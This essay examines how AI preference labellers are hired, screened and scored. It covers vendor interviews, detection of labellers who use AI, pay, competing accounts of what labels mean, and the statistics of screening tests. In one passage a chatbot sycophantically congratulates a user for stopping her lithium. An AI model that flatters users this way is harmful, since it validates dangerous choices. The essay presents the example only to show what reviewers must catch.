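Mercor, one of the best-known vendors, was earning roughly $2 billion a year in revenue by June 2026, according to bianet, an independent news site in Istanbul. Bianet's report also covers Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and describes the recruitment process from the worker's side.

The applicants include laid-off professionals, writers short of work and recent graduates with advanced degrees. bianet reports that they all begin with a video interview with an AI avatar, which has a name such as Zara or Maya. The software evaluates the technical depth of the answers. It also counts every "um" and "like", measures words per minute, and uses cadence, enunciation and pacing to estimate how logically the applicant thinks.

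Labellers read and type all day, so it is hard to see why they need good pacing. The measure could also count against people speaking their second or third language, some of whom would be the best judges of whether a joke about Algerians is cruel. One Reddit user, who described themselves as an engineer who speaks English, French and Arabic, asked for advice on passing Mercor's interview. The replies came from people with doctorates and experience of AI work who had not won contracts either and could see no pattern in who did.

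This evidence comes from a few workers and some Reddit posts, and disappointed applicants are not neutral judges of a hiring process. Vendors may also hire through other routes that these workers did not encounter.

Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. A rate that low shows that many people apply for each place, but not that the vendor picks the right ones. If 5,000 people apply for 75 places, the acceptance rate is 1.5% whether the vendor reads every application carefully or picks people at random.

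One applicant, whom bianet calls Victoria, was a freelance communications specialist. A vendor hired her after an automated interview to work on a project for a leading AI laboratory. She found the onboarding steep and isolating, with no one to guide her. Workers asked about faulty tasks and changing guidelines on Slack, but team leaders rarely replied, and some had set their status to "Don't tag me!"

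In 2020, OpenAI's summarisation labellers could bring hard cases to office hours. If nobody explains a new guideline, each labeller has to guess what it means, and the labels will reflect those guesses however well the labellers did in the interview.

### Catching labellers who use AI

Once labellers start work, much of the checking is about whether they are doing it themselves. Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects in September 2026, and two of them knew of people who had lost their places for using AI. "In a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught," one contractor told him. Another admitted to having used AI, saying they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. This contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

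Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

If a labeller pastes two responses into a chatbot and copies its choice, the vendor's interview matters little, because the person who passed it isn't making the judgment. Developers also use AI graders openly, but then they know which model made each judgment and can check its accuracy. A labeller who secretly uses a chatbot adds the chatbot's choices to data that the developer believes came from people.

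The vendors rely on other contractors to catch workers who use AI. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, these reviewers may not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. They also may not use AI tools, including Grammarly and automatic translation, for their own reviews and comments. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and they judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell the worker what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

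The last instruction is sensible if the suspicion is correct. But a labeller wrongly suspected for working quickly and using dashes would get no hint of what to change and no evidence to dispute. Cox gives no figure for how often reviewers are wrong, and it is unclear how anyone would find out, since the guidance treats detection software as worthless and guilty workers have good reason to deny the accusation.

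A fourth contractor, who had trained models for "various AI companies", told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. Cox does not say whether OpenAI was among the companies. The contractor doubted that the bad ratings made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating responses too.

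That is probably true in a large pool, but it would have been less true at Anthropic in 2022, when each of the busiest workers supplied about 4% of the data. Shared questions like those OpenAI used for summaries would catch this behaviour fairly quickly. The least proficient of OpenAI's summary labellers still agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. Someone choosing between two summaries at random would agree about half the time, and would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 65% over 100 questions. A saboteur would score even lower and be easier to spot, unless they behaved well whenever they recognised a test question.

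### Expertise, diligence and harm

None of the vendor checks that Cox and bianet describe would show whether a labeller can recognise harm. The interview tests expertise and spoken language, and the search for AI use checks for honesty and effort. Mercor says it hires people for their "expertise and judgement". A vendor can confirm expertise with a degree certificate and a few technical questions, but it would need examples of harm to test judgement about harm.

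Not all earlier developers tested labellers on sensitive material either. InstructGPT's flagging exercise and Meta's second test did so directly. Sparrow's check questions may have done so when the rule concerned something like threats or insults, but they were meant to be easy. Anthropic relied on its workers' sense of harm without testing it first, and OpenAI's summarisation project had little need for such a test.

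Much of today's work calls for testing expertise. A vendor that wants difficult questions about the taxation of trusts should hire a tax lawyer, and it doesn't matter much whether she notices slurs. Other projects need different people. An earlier investigation by 404 Media, Cox's publication, described an OpenAI project called Lily, in which hundreds of contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses in real conversations. Among other things, they check whether ChatGPT has been sycophantic or has presented itself as too human.

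Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she has stopped taking her lithium and has never felt better, and it congratulates her on trusting her instincts. A reviewer needs to recognise that this supportive reply is dangerous. A psychiatric nurse probably would, and so would many people who have lived with someone with bipolar disorder. A physicist who had given a fluent, well-paced interview might rate the response highly for its warmth. Some vendors probably set special tests for projects like this, but the contractors' accounts do not mention any.

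### Pay, deadlines and ratings

A labeller who is good at spotting harm still needs enough time to read. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the union and the advocacy group TechEquity. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

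The union campaigns for these workers, and the sample of 160 people is small. The report also covers jobs such as rating search results for Google, so not every respondent trains language models. Even so, the complaints about time resemble Victoria's. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and refused to pay for tasks that took longer. A labeller with four minutes to read a long conversation about a custody dispute may not reach the line where the model suggests hiding the child's passport.

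Working quickly is also risky, because reviewers on the OpenAI projects treat very fast work as a sign of AI use. On a project with both rules, careful labellers could lose money for working slowly, and reviewers could suspect skilled labellers of using AI because they work fast.

The median wage in the union's survey was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 an hour and eight unpaid hours would earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

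Victoria's income fell for the same reason. While the client was cutting the time per task, the project's workforce tripled, and new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over her last two weeks. She left after a little more than two months, so the vendor lost a worker it had interviewed just as she had learned the work.

Some of these disputes have reached the courts. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over workers' employment status, unpaid waiting time, intrusive screen monitoring and the psychological harm of evaluating disturbing content. That month, Mercor faced several class actions after a security breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. The video interview therefore carries a risk for applicants that a written test would not.

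Workers also object to the ratings and filters that decide who gets tasks. The Communications Workers of America lists unclear evaluation metrics and sudden loss of access to work among the problems workers face. On Victoria's project, people with mortgages worried openly that one badly rated task or one missed midnight update would end their contracts.

Older platforms have a version of the same problem. Anthropic required workers to have "master" status, which Amazon awarded, so Amazon's judgment could exclude people before Anthropic had read any of their writing. Those without the status had no chance to show that Amazon was wrong. Workers on Anthropic's list could at least complain to the researchers directly. When a slower version of the model reduced what they could earn, they reported it, and Bai and colleagues raised the pay.

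Good relations with a team leader offer workers only limited protection. Deniz, another worker who spoke to bianet under a false name, spent two years on a project for the Russian search company Yandex. Yandex pays less than Mercor or Outlier but has a reputation for steadier work and better management. Then Deniz and the rest of his 30-person team learned by email that the project was over.

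## Three accounts of what a labeller's judgment stands for

OpenAI marked candidates down for disagreeing with its researchers, while Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what was harmful. Whether either company chose well depends on what it wanted the labels for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles labellers may have. They may apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for (extension), give the designers information (evidence), or have some right to decide how the model behaves (authority).

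### What each account asks of a labeller

On the extension account, labellers should answer as the designers would. A designer who thinks a label is wrong can change it, because the label is only an estimate of the designer's view.

On the evidence account, a label gives designers a reason to believe something, even if they had thought otherwise. The label may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's view, such as whether Catholics would find a cartoon insulting. Coyne notes that labellers can provide evidence of a community's view either because they are good at detecting it or because they belong to a representative sample.

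On the authority account, the designers must follow the labels because of who the labellers are. Coyne compares the labellers to a "mini-legislature". A single labeller lacks this authority, but a group might have it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to accept its decisions. The designers would then follow even a decision they considered mistaken, much as the losing side in a vote accepts the result.

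Coyne works out what each account implies for hiring labellers and checking their work. Applied to a screening test, his reasoning leads to roughly the following:

| Account | Whom to select | What to score | Are researcher labels a proper standard? | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Matches with researcher labels | Yes | A labeller made a mistake, or the instructions were unclear |
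| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Answers to questions with known answers | Only if the researchers know the subject | Somebody is wrong, possibly the researchers |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who predict the community well | For predictors, matches with the community's own answers | No | The community is divided, or a predictor is wrong |
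| Authority | A random or representative sample | At most, whether people understand the task | No | People want different things and need a fair way to decide |

The accounts also differ on how to combine labellers' judgments. If 60% of labellers call a response offensive, designers who hold the extension account can record "offensive" and treat the other 40% as noise. If designers want to know what a community thinks, the 60–40 split is the finding, which a single label would hide. On the authority account, they need a rule that the losing side has reason to accept, and Coyne suggests majority rule as a starting point.

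### One answer about a deaf child

Suppose a couple tell a chatbot that a surgeon has offered their deaf baby daughter a cochlear implant, and ask whether to accept. The chatbot replies, "Yes, and the sooner the better, so that she can have a normal life." The researchers think the answer is warm and clear. Ruth, a deaf candidate who grew up signing, flags it because of the word "normal".

Ruth's screening test has 40 items, eight of them about deafness. She agrees with the researchers on 29 of the other 32 items but on none of those eight, so she scores 72.5%, below the 75% cut-off. On the extension account, the test has worked, because if OpenAI hired her, its researchers would have to keep correcting her labels.

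If the designers want to know what deaf people find insulting, however, they were wrong to exclude Ruth, because the researchers marked her against people who knew less about it than she did. Suppose the designers had put the eight items to a sample of deaf people, and Ruth had matched the majority on seven. Marked against the majority's answers on those items, she would have scored 36 out of 40, or 90%.

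Ruth may still be a poor source on whether an early operation leads to better speech, since being deaf doesn't give her an audiologist's expertise. On the authority account, neither of her scores matters. If a lottery had picked her, the developer could not remove her for disagreeing. Nor would her good judgment give her a right to decide for others if she had applied through a freelancing site.

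Ruth's flag also leaves it unclear whether the medical claim is false, the wording is insulting, or an assistant should not advise parents on the subject at all. Coyne recommends that developers separate such questions and use different labellers and checks for each. In his examples, he treats judgments about the accuracy of a medication dose as evidence about facts, judgments about the offensiveness of words from popular songs as evidence about a community, and choices between an excited and a neutral tone mainly as extension.

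The developer would then have to combine the separate judgments when training the model. Coyne admits that he does not specify how to weight them, but he points out that a single overall ranking already contains weights that nobody chose explicitly.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic defeat their own purposes?

Coyne argues that developers who mix these accounts can undermine their own work, which he calls self-defeat. He classes InstructGPT under extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But OpenAI also tested whether candidates could spot sensitive speech and asked which groups they felt able to judge for, which suggests it wanted their independent knowledge. Coyne considers this a minor case of self-defeat and doubts that any coherent combination of the accounts explains it.

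Coyne's own paper allows that designers can have "nested" preferences, meaning that they want the model to follow somebody else's standard. A designer might say, "I want the model to avoid what deaf people find insulting, whatever I think of it myself." Hiring labellers for that purpose is coherent, and it matches OpenAI's stated aim of finding people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. OpenAI's definition of sensitive content also refers to strong negative feelings, which were presumably not just the researchers' own.

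But Coyne says that designers with nested preferences should select labellers for how well they track the outside standard, not for how attuned they are to the designers. Scoring the flagging exercise against the researchers' answers was reasonable for well-known slurs, but not for remarks about groups the researchers knew little about. The charge of self-defeat is therefore a stronger objection to OpenAI's scoring method than to its aim.

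Agreement between researchers and labellers would not reveal the problem, because both can make the same mistake. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked 753 people in the United States how offensive they found comments on cable news videos, and how offensive they thought people of other political affiliations would find them. Democrats and Independents predicted each other's answers reasonably well. They predicted Republicans' answers poorly, yet their predictions about Republicans agreed more closely than any other two groups' predictions about the third. Republicans were the worst predictors overall.

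Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a team of Democrats and Independents would give consistent answers about Republicans that might not reflect what Republicans think. The study concerned US politics and compared groups, so some individuals may have predicted much better than their group did overall. A developer would need Republicans' own answers to identify those individuals.

Coyne's example from Anthropic is less convincing. He places the company's method mainly under evidence, because it relied on workers' own understanding and the wisdom of the crowd. He objects that Anthropic diluted the workers' judgment with the researchers' by keeping a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. In their account of data collection, Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems. Workers may have raised hard cases there too, but the researchers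 who described answering questions about edge cases in a shared chat room were OpenAI's.

A researcher can tell a worker a fact, such as that a link is dead, without spoiling the evidence, but telling her that a joke is harmless would spoil it by making the judgment for her.

Bai and colleagues called the 63% agreement between workers and researchers "poor", which may be a better sign of mixed aims. It certainly was poor on the extension account. But if the workers were there to provide independent evidence, some disagreement was part of what Anthropic was paying for, though a rate that low could also reflect careless work.

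### Who stays responsible

Coyne calls his more serious charge misattribution. A developer might say that experts or the public had shaped its model, while selecting labellers who agreed with its staff and overruling the rest. If the model then caused harm, some of the responsibility would seem to have shifted to the labellers, although the developer had kept most of the control. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from earlier work on information technology.

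He presents this as a risk and does not name a developer that has done it on purpose. InstructGPT is a poor example because its researchers acknowledged their own influence. A clearer example would be a company that advertised an assistant "shaped by 5,000 people in 50 countries" after dismissing every labeller who agreed with its staff less than three-quarters of the time.

Outsiders would struggle to catch such a company. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Without the selection rules, they can't tell whether the 5,000 people were free to disagree.

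*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes labellers as having enormous power over how a model behaves, since their preferences change its outputs. That is true of their combined effect, but contractors who can lose their jobs for wrong answers have no authority in Coyne's sense. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) finds that a model's creators also influence it through how they design its fine-tuning and structure the labellers' work. Even a developer that honestly accepts its labellers' decisions has usually chosen the labellers, the questions and how to count the answers, and it should remain responsible for those choices.

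### The best case for each account

Under the extension account, the designers' judgment determines what the model does, so they are clearly to blame for a bad answer and can't excuse it by pointing to a vote. Coyne also thinks companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, which carries the most weight in matters of style.

Consistency is another advantage. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish "prescriptive" labelling, in which people apply a single belief stated in guidelines, from "descriptive" labelling, in which they apply their own beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinions, another followed detailed guidelines, and a control group received only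 a short definition of hate speech.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is the version of kappa for more than two people. Detailed guidelines made a large difference, but a short definition made no detectable difference. The control group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the people who gave their own opinions.

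This lends some support to Coyne's suspicion that vague instructions produce a mixture of labels, because some people guess what the company wants and others give their own views. He cites OpenAI's instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". OpenAI also explained each word with examples, but for borderline cases it told labellers to consider which response they would rather receive.

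Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let outsiders see a developer's position and challenge it. High agreement does not make the position right. If the guidelines had said that "normal" is never an insult, the labellers would probably have agreed on that too.

The case for the evidence account is that designers don't know everything. They may never have met a deaf person or worked in a pharmacy, and Coyne argues that it would be irrational for them to ignore good evidence from people who have. Several labellers can also be more reliable than one. If each of five labellers has an independent 70% chance of answering a factual question correctly, the chance that the majority is right is

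$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{5-k} \approx 0.84$$

This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that each labeller is right more often than not and that their mistakes are independent. If each had a 30% chance of being right, the majority would be right 16% of the time. Adding more Democrats who share a misconception about Republicans would not help, because their mistakes would not be independent.

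The case for authority is strongest where reasonable people persistently disagree and no fact settles the matter. One such question may be whether an assistant should recommend implants to the parents of deaf children. Leaving it to a few designers is hard to justify to everyone affected, and better information alone might not resolve it.

It is less clear that paid labellers can hold this kind of authority, since they answer to the designers. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise the governments themselves, and a developer could similarly avoid interfering once it had set up the process. The comparison works only if labellers have something like an agency's protection from dismissal, which few contractors have.

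Coyne would also use the authority account to decide whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. This seems a bad case to start with, because a representative panel might vote to have the assistant withhold a well-established fact.

### Diverse pools and representative pools

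Coyne distinguishes "diverse" labellers from "representative" ones, though people often ask for both together. A diverse pool includes a wide range of relevant differences, while a representative pool roughly matches the proportions in the population.

A small team of labellers can rarely include members of small groups and also match each group's share of the population. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a randomly chosen team of 40 has a 67% chance of including none of its members. A developer could deliberately hire two, but the group would then make up 5% of the team.

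The developer should hire the two if it wants to discover harms that outsiders would miss, because that requires covering many kinds of experience. If it wants to estimate what the population thinks, it should choose a representative sample much larger than 40. Representation also matters on the authority account, because the labellers' claim to decide depends on being representative, though very small minorities may need extra influence.

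Large samples of labellers are expensive. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used many more examples but collected only one label for most comparisons.

Diversity among labellers can matter even on the extension account, although Coyne considers concerns about it misplaced there and would even expect the labellers to resemble the designers. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group even when everyone applies the same guidelines, because guidelines have gaps that labellers fill with their own judgment. Designers who want to follow other groups' standards have a further reason to hire people who know those standards.

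### Labellers without a settled view

Coyne's paper appeared in June 2026 and seems to have no published reply yet. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labellers' responses often represent no genuine preference, and that developers should check what the responses measure before refining how they use them.

This is a problem both for treating labels as evidence of a community's views and for treating them as having authority. A labeller who has never thought about cochlear implants and picks an answer in 40 seconds reveals little about what their community thinks, and their vote is a weak reason to overrule anyone. It is less of a problem for the extension account, because labellers need no opinion of their own if they can apply the designers' instructions.

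*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) holds that people develop their values by putting them into words. It recommends that labelling tools help people work out the considerations behind a choice instead of only recording the choice. In its user study, participants described the ideal answer to a disputed request and the factors an assistant had to get right. The study had only five participants, all computer science graduate students likely to have views on alignment already, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for contractors paid by the task.

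*Label from Somewhere* (2026) objects to treating labellers as interchangeable instruments and proposes that, as they work, they consider how their social position affects their judgments. If Ruth could add that she grew up signing and that the word "normal" implies her life isn't normal, a designer would be less likely to mistake her flag for carelessness. He might still keep the recommendation about the implant and remove the word "normal".

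## What a screening test can and cannot measure

A screening test gives each candidate a few scores. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of test items on which the candidate and the researchers gave the same answer. OpenAI's soft cut-off for InstructGPT's flagging exercise was 75%. How demanding that was depends on how many of the items were sensitive, which Ouyang and colleagues do not report.

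### Agreement and chance

Suppose a test has 40 items and the researchers consider eight of them, or 20%, sensitive. A candidate who does no work and flags nothing agrees with the researchers about the other 32 items, scores 80% and passes. A candidate who spots six of the eight sensitive items but also flags eight harmless ones scores 75%, so percent agreement ranks them below someone who spotted none.

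The formula for Cohen's kappa shows how it corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the actual agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the candidate and the researchers each flagged as many items as they did but picked them at random. For the candidate who flags nothing, *p*ₑ is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same as the actual agreement, so kappa is zero. The second candidate flagged 14 of the 40 items (35%), so *p*ₑ is 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.59 and kappa is 0.39.

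The table adds two more invented candidates.

| Candidate | Sensitive items found | Harmless items flagged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 8 | 0 of 32 | 80% | 0 |
| Finds most, with many false alarms | 6 of 8 | 8 of 32 | 75% | 0.39 |
| Flags only the worst | 4 of 8 | 0 of 32 | 90% | 0.62 |
| Flags freely | 8 of 8 | 6 of 32 | 85% | 0.63 |

The last two candidates have almost the same kappa, but one would miss half of the sensitive material, while the other would catch all of it and raise six false alarms. Which one to hire depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so a developer should look at the counts of misses and false alarms as well as kappa.

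The same percentage can also mean different things in different exercises. When a candidate ranks pairs of responses, guessing gives about 50% agreement, so a score of 75% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. On the flagging test above, a candidate who flagged nothing would score higher than 75%.

### How often luck decides

A candidate who took the test again with 40 new items would probably get a different score. Call the share of all such items on which she would match the researchers her true agreement. If it is 70%, she deserves to fail a test with a 75% cut-off, but she passes whenever she happens to match on 30 or more of the 40 items:

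$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=30}^{40}\binom{40}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{40-k} \approx 0.31$$

By the same calculation, someone whose true agreement is 80% fails about 16% of the time.

These errors matter more when good candidates are scarce. If 150 applicants have a true agreement of 70% and 50 have 80%, about 46 of the first group and 42 of the second will pass, so more than half of those who pass will have a true agreement below the cut-off.

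A longer test reduces errors, but slowly. With a test four times as long (160 items) and the same cut-off, the weaker candidate still passes about 10% of the time and the stronger one fails about 5% of the time. Requiring candidates to pass more exercises also lowers their chance of passing overall. Someone with an 84% chance of passing each of two independent exercises has only a 70% chance of passing both. OpenAI sensibly made its cut-offs soft, since a difference of one or two items is mostly luck.

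The problem is worst for sensitive items, which matter most. If only eight of the 40 items are sensitive, a candidate who would catch half of all sensitive material has a 14% chance of catching at least six of the eight and appearing vigilant.

### Careless labellers and careful dissenters

Adding more items would not fix everything, because two people can have the same true rate of agreement with the researchers for different reasons. Suppose Pavel and Amina each match the researchers on 28 of 40 items. Pavel reads 16 items properly and gets them all right, then guesses the other 24 and gets half of them right. Amina reads every item properly. Nearly all of her 12 mismatches concern arranged marriage and religious dress, where the researchers saw kindly concern in the model's replies and she saw contempt for women like her sister. Both score 70%, so a strict 75% cut-off removes them.

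Each mismatch lowers the score by the same amount, so the developer can't tell from the score which candidate was careless. It could find out by showing them the same items again a week later. Amina would give nearly all the same answers. Pavel would read a given item properly on both occasions only 16% of the time. In the other 84% of cases at least one of his answers would be a guess, and it would match the other half the time. He would therefore agree with himself on about 58% of items:

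$$0.16 + 0.84 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

The subjects of the mismatches are another clue, since Pavel's would be scattered across the test and Amina's would cluster around related subjects. Neither check requires deciding who is right about arranged marriage.

A developer that skips these checks may never notice that it has excluded people like Amina. The team it hires will agree with the researchers and seem reliable, partly because those people are not on it.

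Selecting for agreement is also common outside the large laboratories. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 people who had posted data tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some took the most common answer as correct and rejected work that differed from it. Others compared workers' answers with a small set they had labelled themselves. They typically did not ask who had produced data that looked good, but they blamed "bad actors" for data that looked bad. Most of the interviewees were researchers, and students had found many of them through their own contacts, so the interviews are weak evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic behave. They do show that people who pay for labels can easily come to treat disagreement as cheating.

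Some scoring systems are designed to be fairer. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) used one called CrowdTruth, which scores labellers, items and labels together so that a labeller does not get a low score merely because she worked on ambiguous items. But each labeller's score still measures how far she agrees with the others. It would protect Amina on items that divided everybody, but do little for her where everyone else agreed and she had noticed something they hadn't.

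### Does claiming to know a group predict its answers?

A test that compares workers' answers with the researchers' own may not measure the ability the developer wants. Rothschild and colleagues argue that the filters their interviewees used fall short on both reliability (giving similar results when repeated) and validity (measuring what they are supposed to measure). The filters were also arbitrary. One interviewee required workers to have had 95% of their past work approved, another required 98%, and a third required 99% even though they said they wanted to reach the general public.

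OpenAI's question about which cultural groups a candidate felt comfortable judging for raises the same doubts. To test it, a researcher would have to ask people how comfortable they felt, have them predict how a group's members would react, and see whether the more comfortable people predicted better. The closest evidence is the study by Weerasooriya and colleagues, in which whole political groups agreed in their guesses about outsiders and were wrong. However, the researchers did not compare those guesses with how confident people felt.

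The results also varied by subject. Independents' own reactions to comments about abortion agreed considerably with Republicans', but the two groups showed little or no agreement on comments about guns. On abortion, Republicans and Independents also had similar ideas of what Democrats would find offensive, but these again matched poorly with what Democrats said. An Independent's comfort in judging for Republicans might therefore be justified on one subject but not another. OpenAI asked candidates about "topics or cultural groups", so a candidate could have named a group without specifying topics.

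Pandita and colleagues analysed the same data further. One comment predicted that officials would soon count abortions as covid deaths and ended with an insult to Democrats. About two-thirds of the Democrats who rated it found it offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans and all of the Independents. A candidate who assumed that Democrats would mind it most would have guessed wrongly, though the exact shares mean little because only about 20 people rated each comment.

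Republicans also agreed with one another more about how Democrats and Independents would react than about their own reactions. This may be because they shared a stereotype of the other groups, which is simpler than the mix of opinions real people hold. If so, confident and consistent answers about other groups may be a sign of stereotyping.

The groups also probably didn't have much of a shared view to predict. Pandita and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle many raters and missing answers. It was 0.18 among Democrats, 0.14 among Republicans and 0.21 among Independents, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a second dataset, of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, the figures were between 0.19 and 0.29. Even a Republican would often have been wrong about what another Republican found offensive. A better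 test question would ask candidates what share of a group would object, and would accept "about half" when that was correct.

Some outsiders may still be better predictors than others. Independents predicted Republicans' answers more accurately than Democrats did, and predicted Democrats' answers more accurately than Republicans did. A developer with few Republicans on its team might do better to ask Independents than Democrats how Republicans would answer. But the match between Independents' majority predictions and Republicans' majority answers was only 0.35 on the same scale.

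If a candidate says she is comfortable judging for Catholics, the developer can test how well she does it by giving her 20 items that a sample of Catholics has already rated and asking her to estimate what share of the sample objected to each. It should give the same items to candidates who did not name Catholics. If the two groups of candidates do equally well, their answers about comfort do not predict skill.

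### Labels without a settled preference

Low agreement within a group may also mean that some of its members had no firm opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern, drawing on survey research that goes back to Philip Converse's work in 1964. Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People without a firm opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and labellers also answer because it is their job.

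Ghafouri and colleagues sort labellers' responses into four types. The examples in the table are scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same response on different occasions.

| Type | Meaning | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeller has no preference and answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
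| Constructed preference | The labeller forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The labeller misread the item or misunderstood the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the labeller |
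| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the labeller's values or tastes, perhaps not yet firm | A reply agreeing that a good person can't lead an insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Of the first two types, only a constructed preference is based on a reason. The reply about Kanye could be called balanced or evasive, and the labeller may have noticed each quality on a different day. But it is hard to think of a reason to rate a polite greeting both 10 and 100.

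The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had scored identical responses, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

Those proportions apply only to inconsistent answers, because the researchers had already excluded the consistent ones, so they don't mean that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. The researchers also had to infer what people were thinking from the kind of content. They classified every inconsistency about a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no plausible preference behind it. But the person who gave the greeting a 10 may have just seen a much warmer one.

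In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. No one rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. They judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. About 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and zero to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdowns.

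Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, since the wording seems to have decided the answer. Ignorance may also explain it, because someone who didn't know that boron slows a reactor down could take the second request for a question about efficiency. In that case, the solution would be to find a labeller who knows about reactors, and a test of moral sensitivity would not help. The researchers acknowledge that they had only seven pairs and that a single researcher judged what each pair had in common.

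They also report the finding with the most obvious bearing on screening, which is that leaving out highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The details are in an appendix and are less straightforward. Three language models first sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each labeller and theme, the researchers then calculated

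$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the labeller's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings picked at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that a person's ratings were more alike within a theme than overall. The researchers split the labellers at the median ratio into a consistent half and an inconsistent half. They then repeatedly drew five labellers from each half and five from the whole pool, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of a group of five rated it above 50.

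Using only the consistent half of the annotators reversed the whole pool's verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% figure could be 17 of about 91 prompts, or both groups' 28 reversals out of about 150. If it is the latter, filtering reversed only about 11% of the verdicts. In their discussion, the researchers also describe the change as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", although splitting at the median removes half of them. The appendix describes no comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would also reverse some verdicts on borderline prompts.

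Filtering on this ratio could favour people who judge prompts by topic. Suppose one prompt about privacy asks how schools store grades, and another asks for a particular pupil's home address. A discerning labeller might rate them 10 and 95, while a labeller who reacts to the word "pupil" might rate both of them 80. If their ratings otherwise had a similar spread, the second labeller would get the lower ratio. Judging by topic might be one reason why the half with the lower ratios gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average.

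Repeated answers to identical items would avoid this difficulty. The PRISM cases used them and are more persuasive for that reason. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting labellers in this way would produce a better reward model.

One of their less prominent results counts against screening tests of any kind. Age, education, politics, religion and several psychological measures did almost nothing to predict who would have a high ratio, so a developer could not find these labellers with a questionnaire. The ratio also varied more between harm themes (a variance of 0.036 in the researchers' statistical model) than between labellers (0.008). Whatever the ratio measures, a candidate who scores well on questions about violence may not score well on questions about money.

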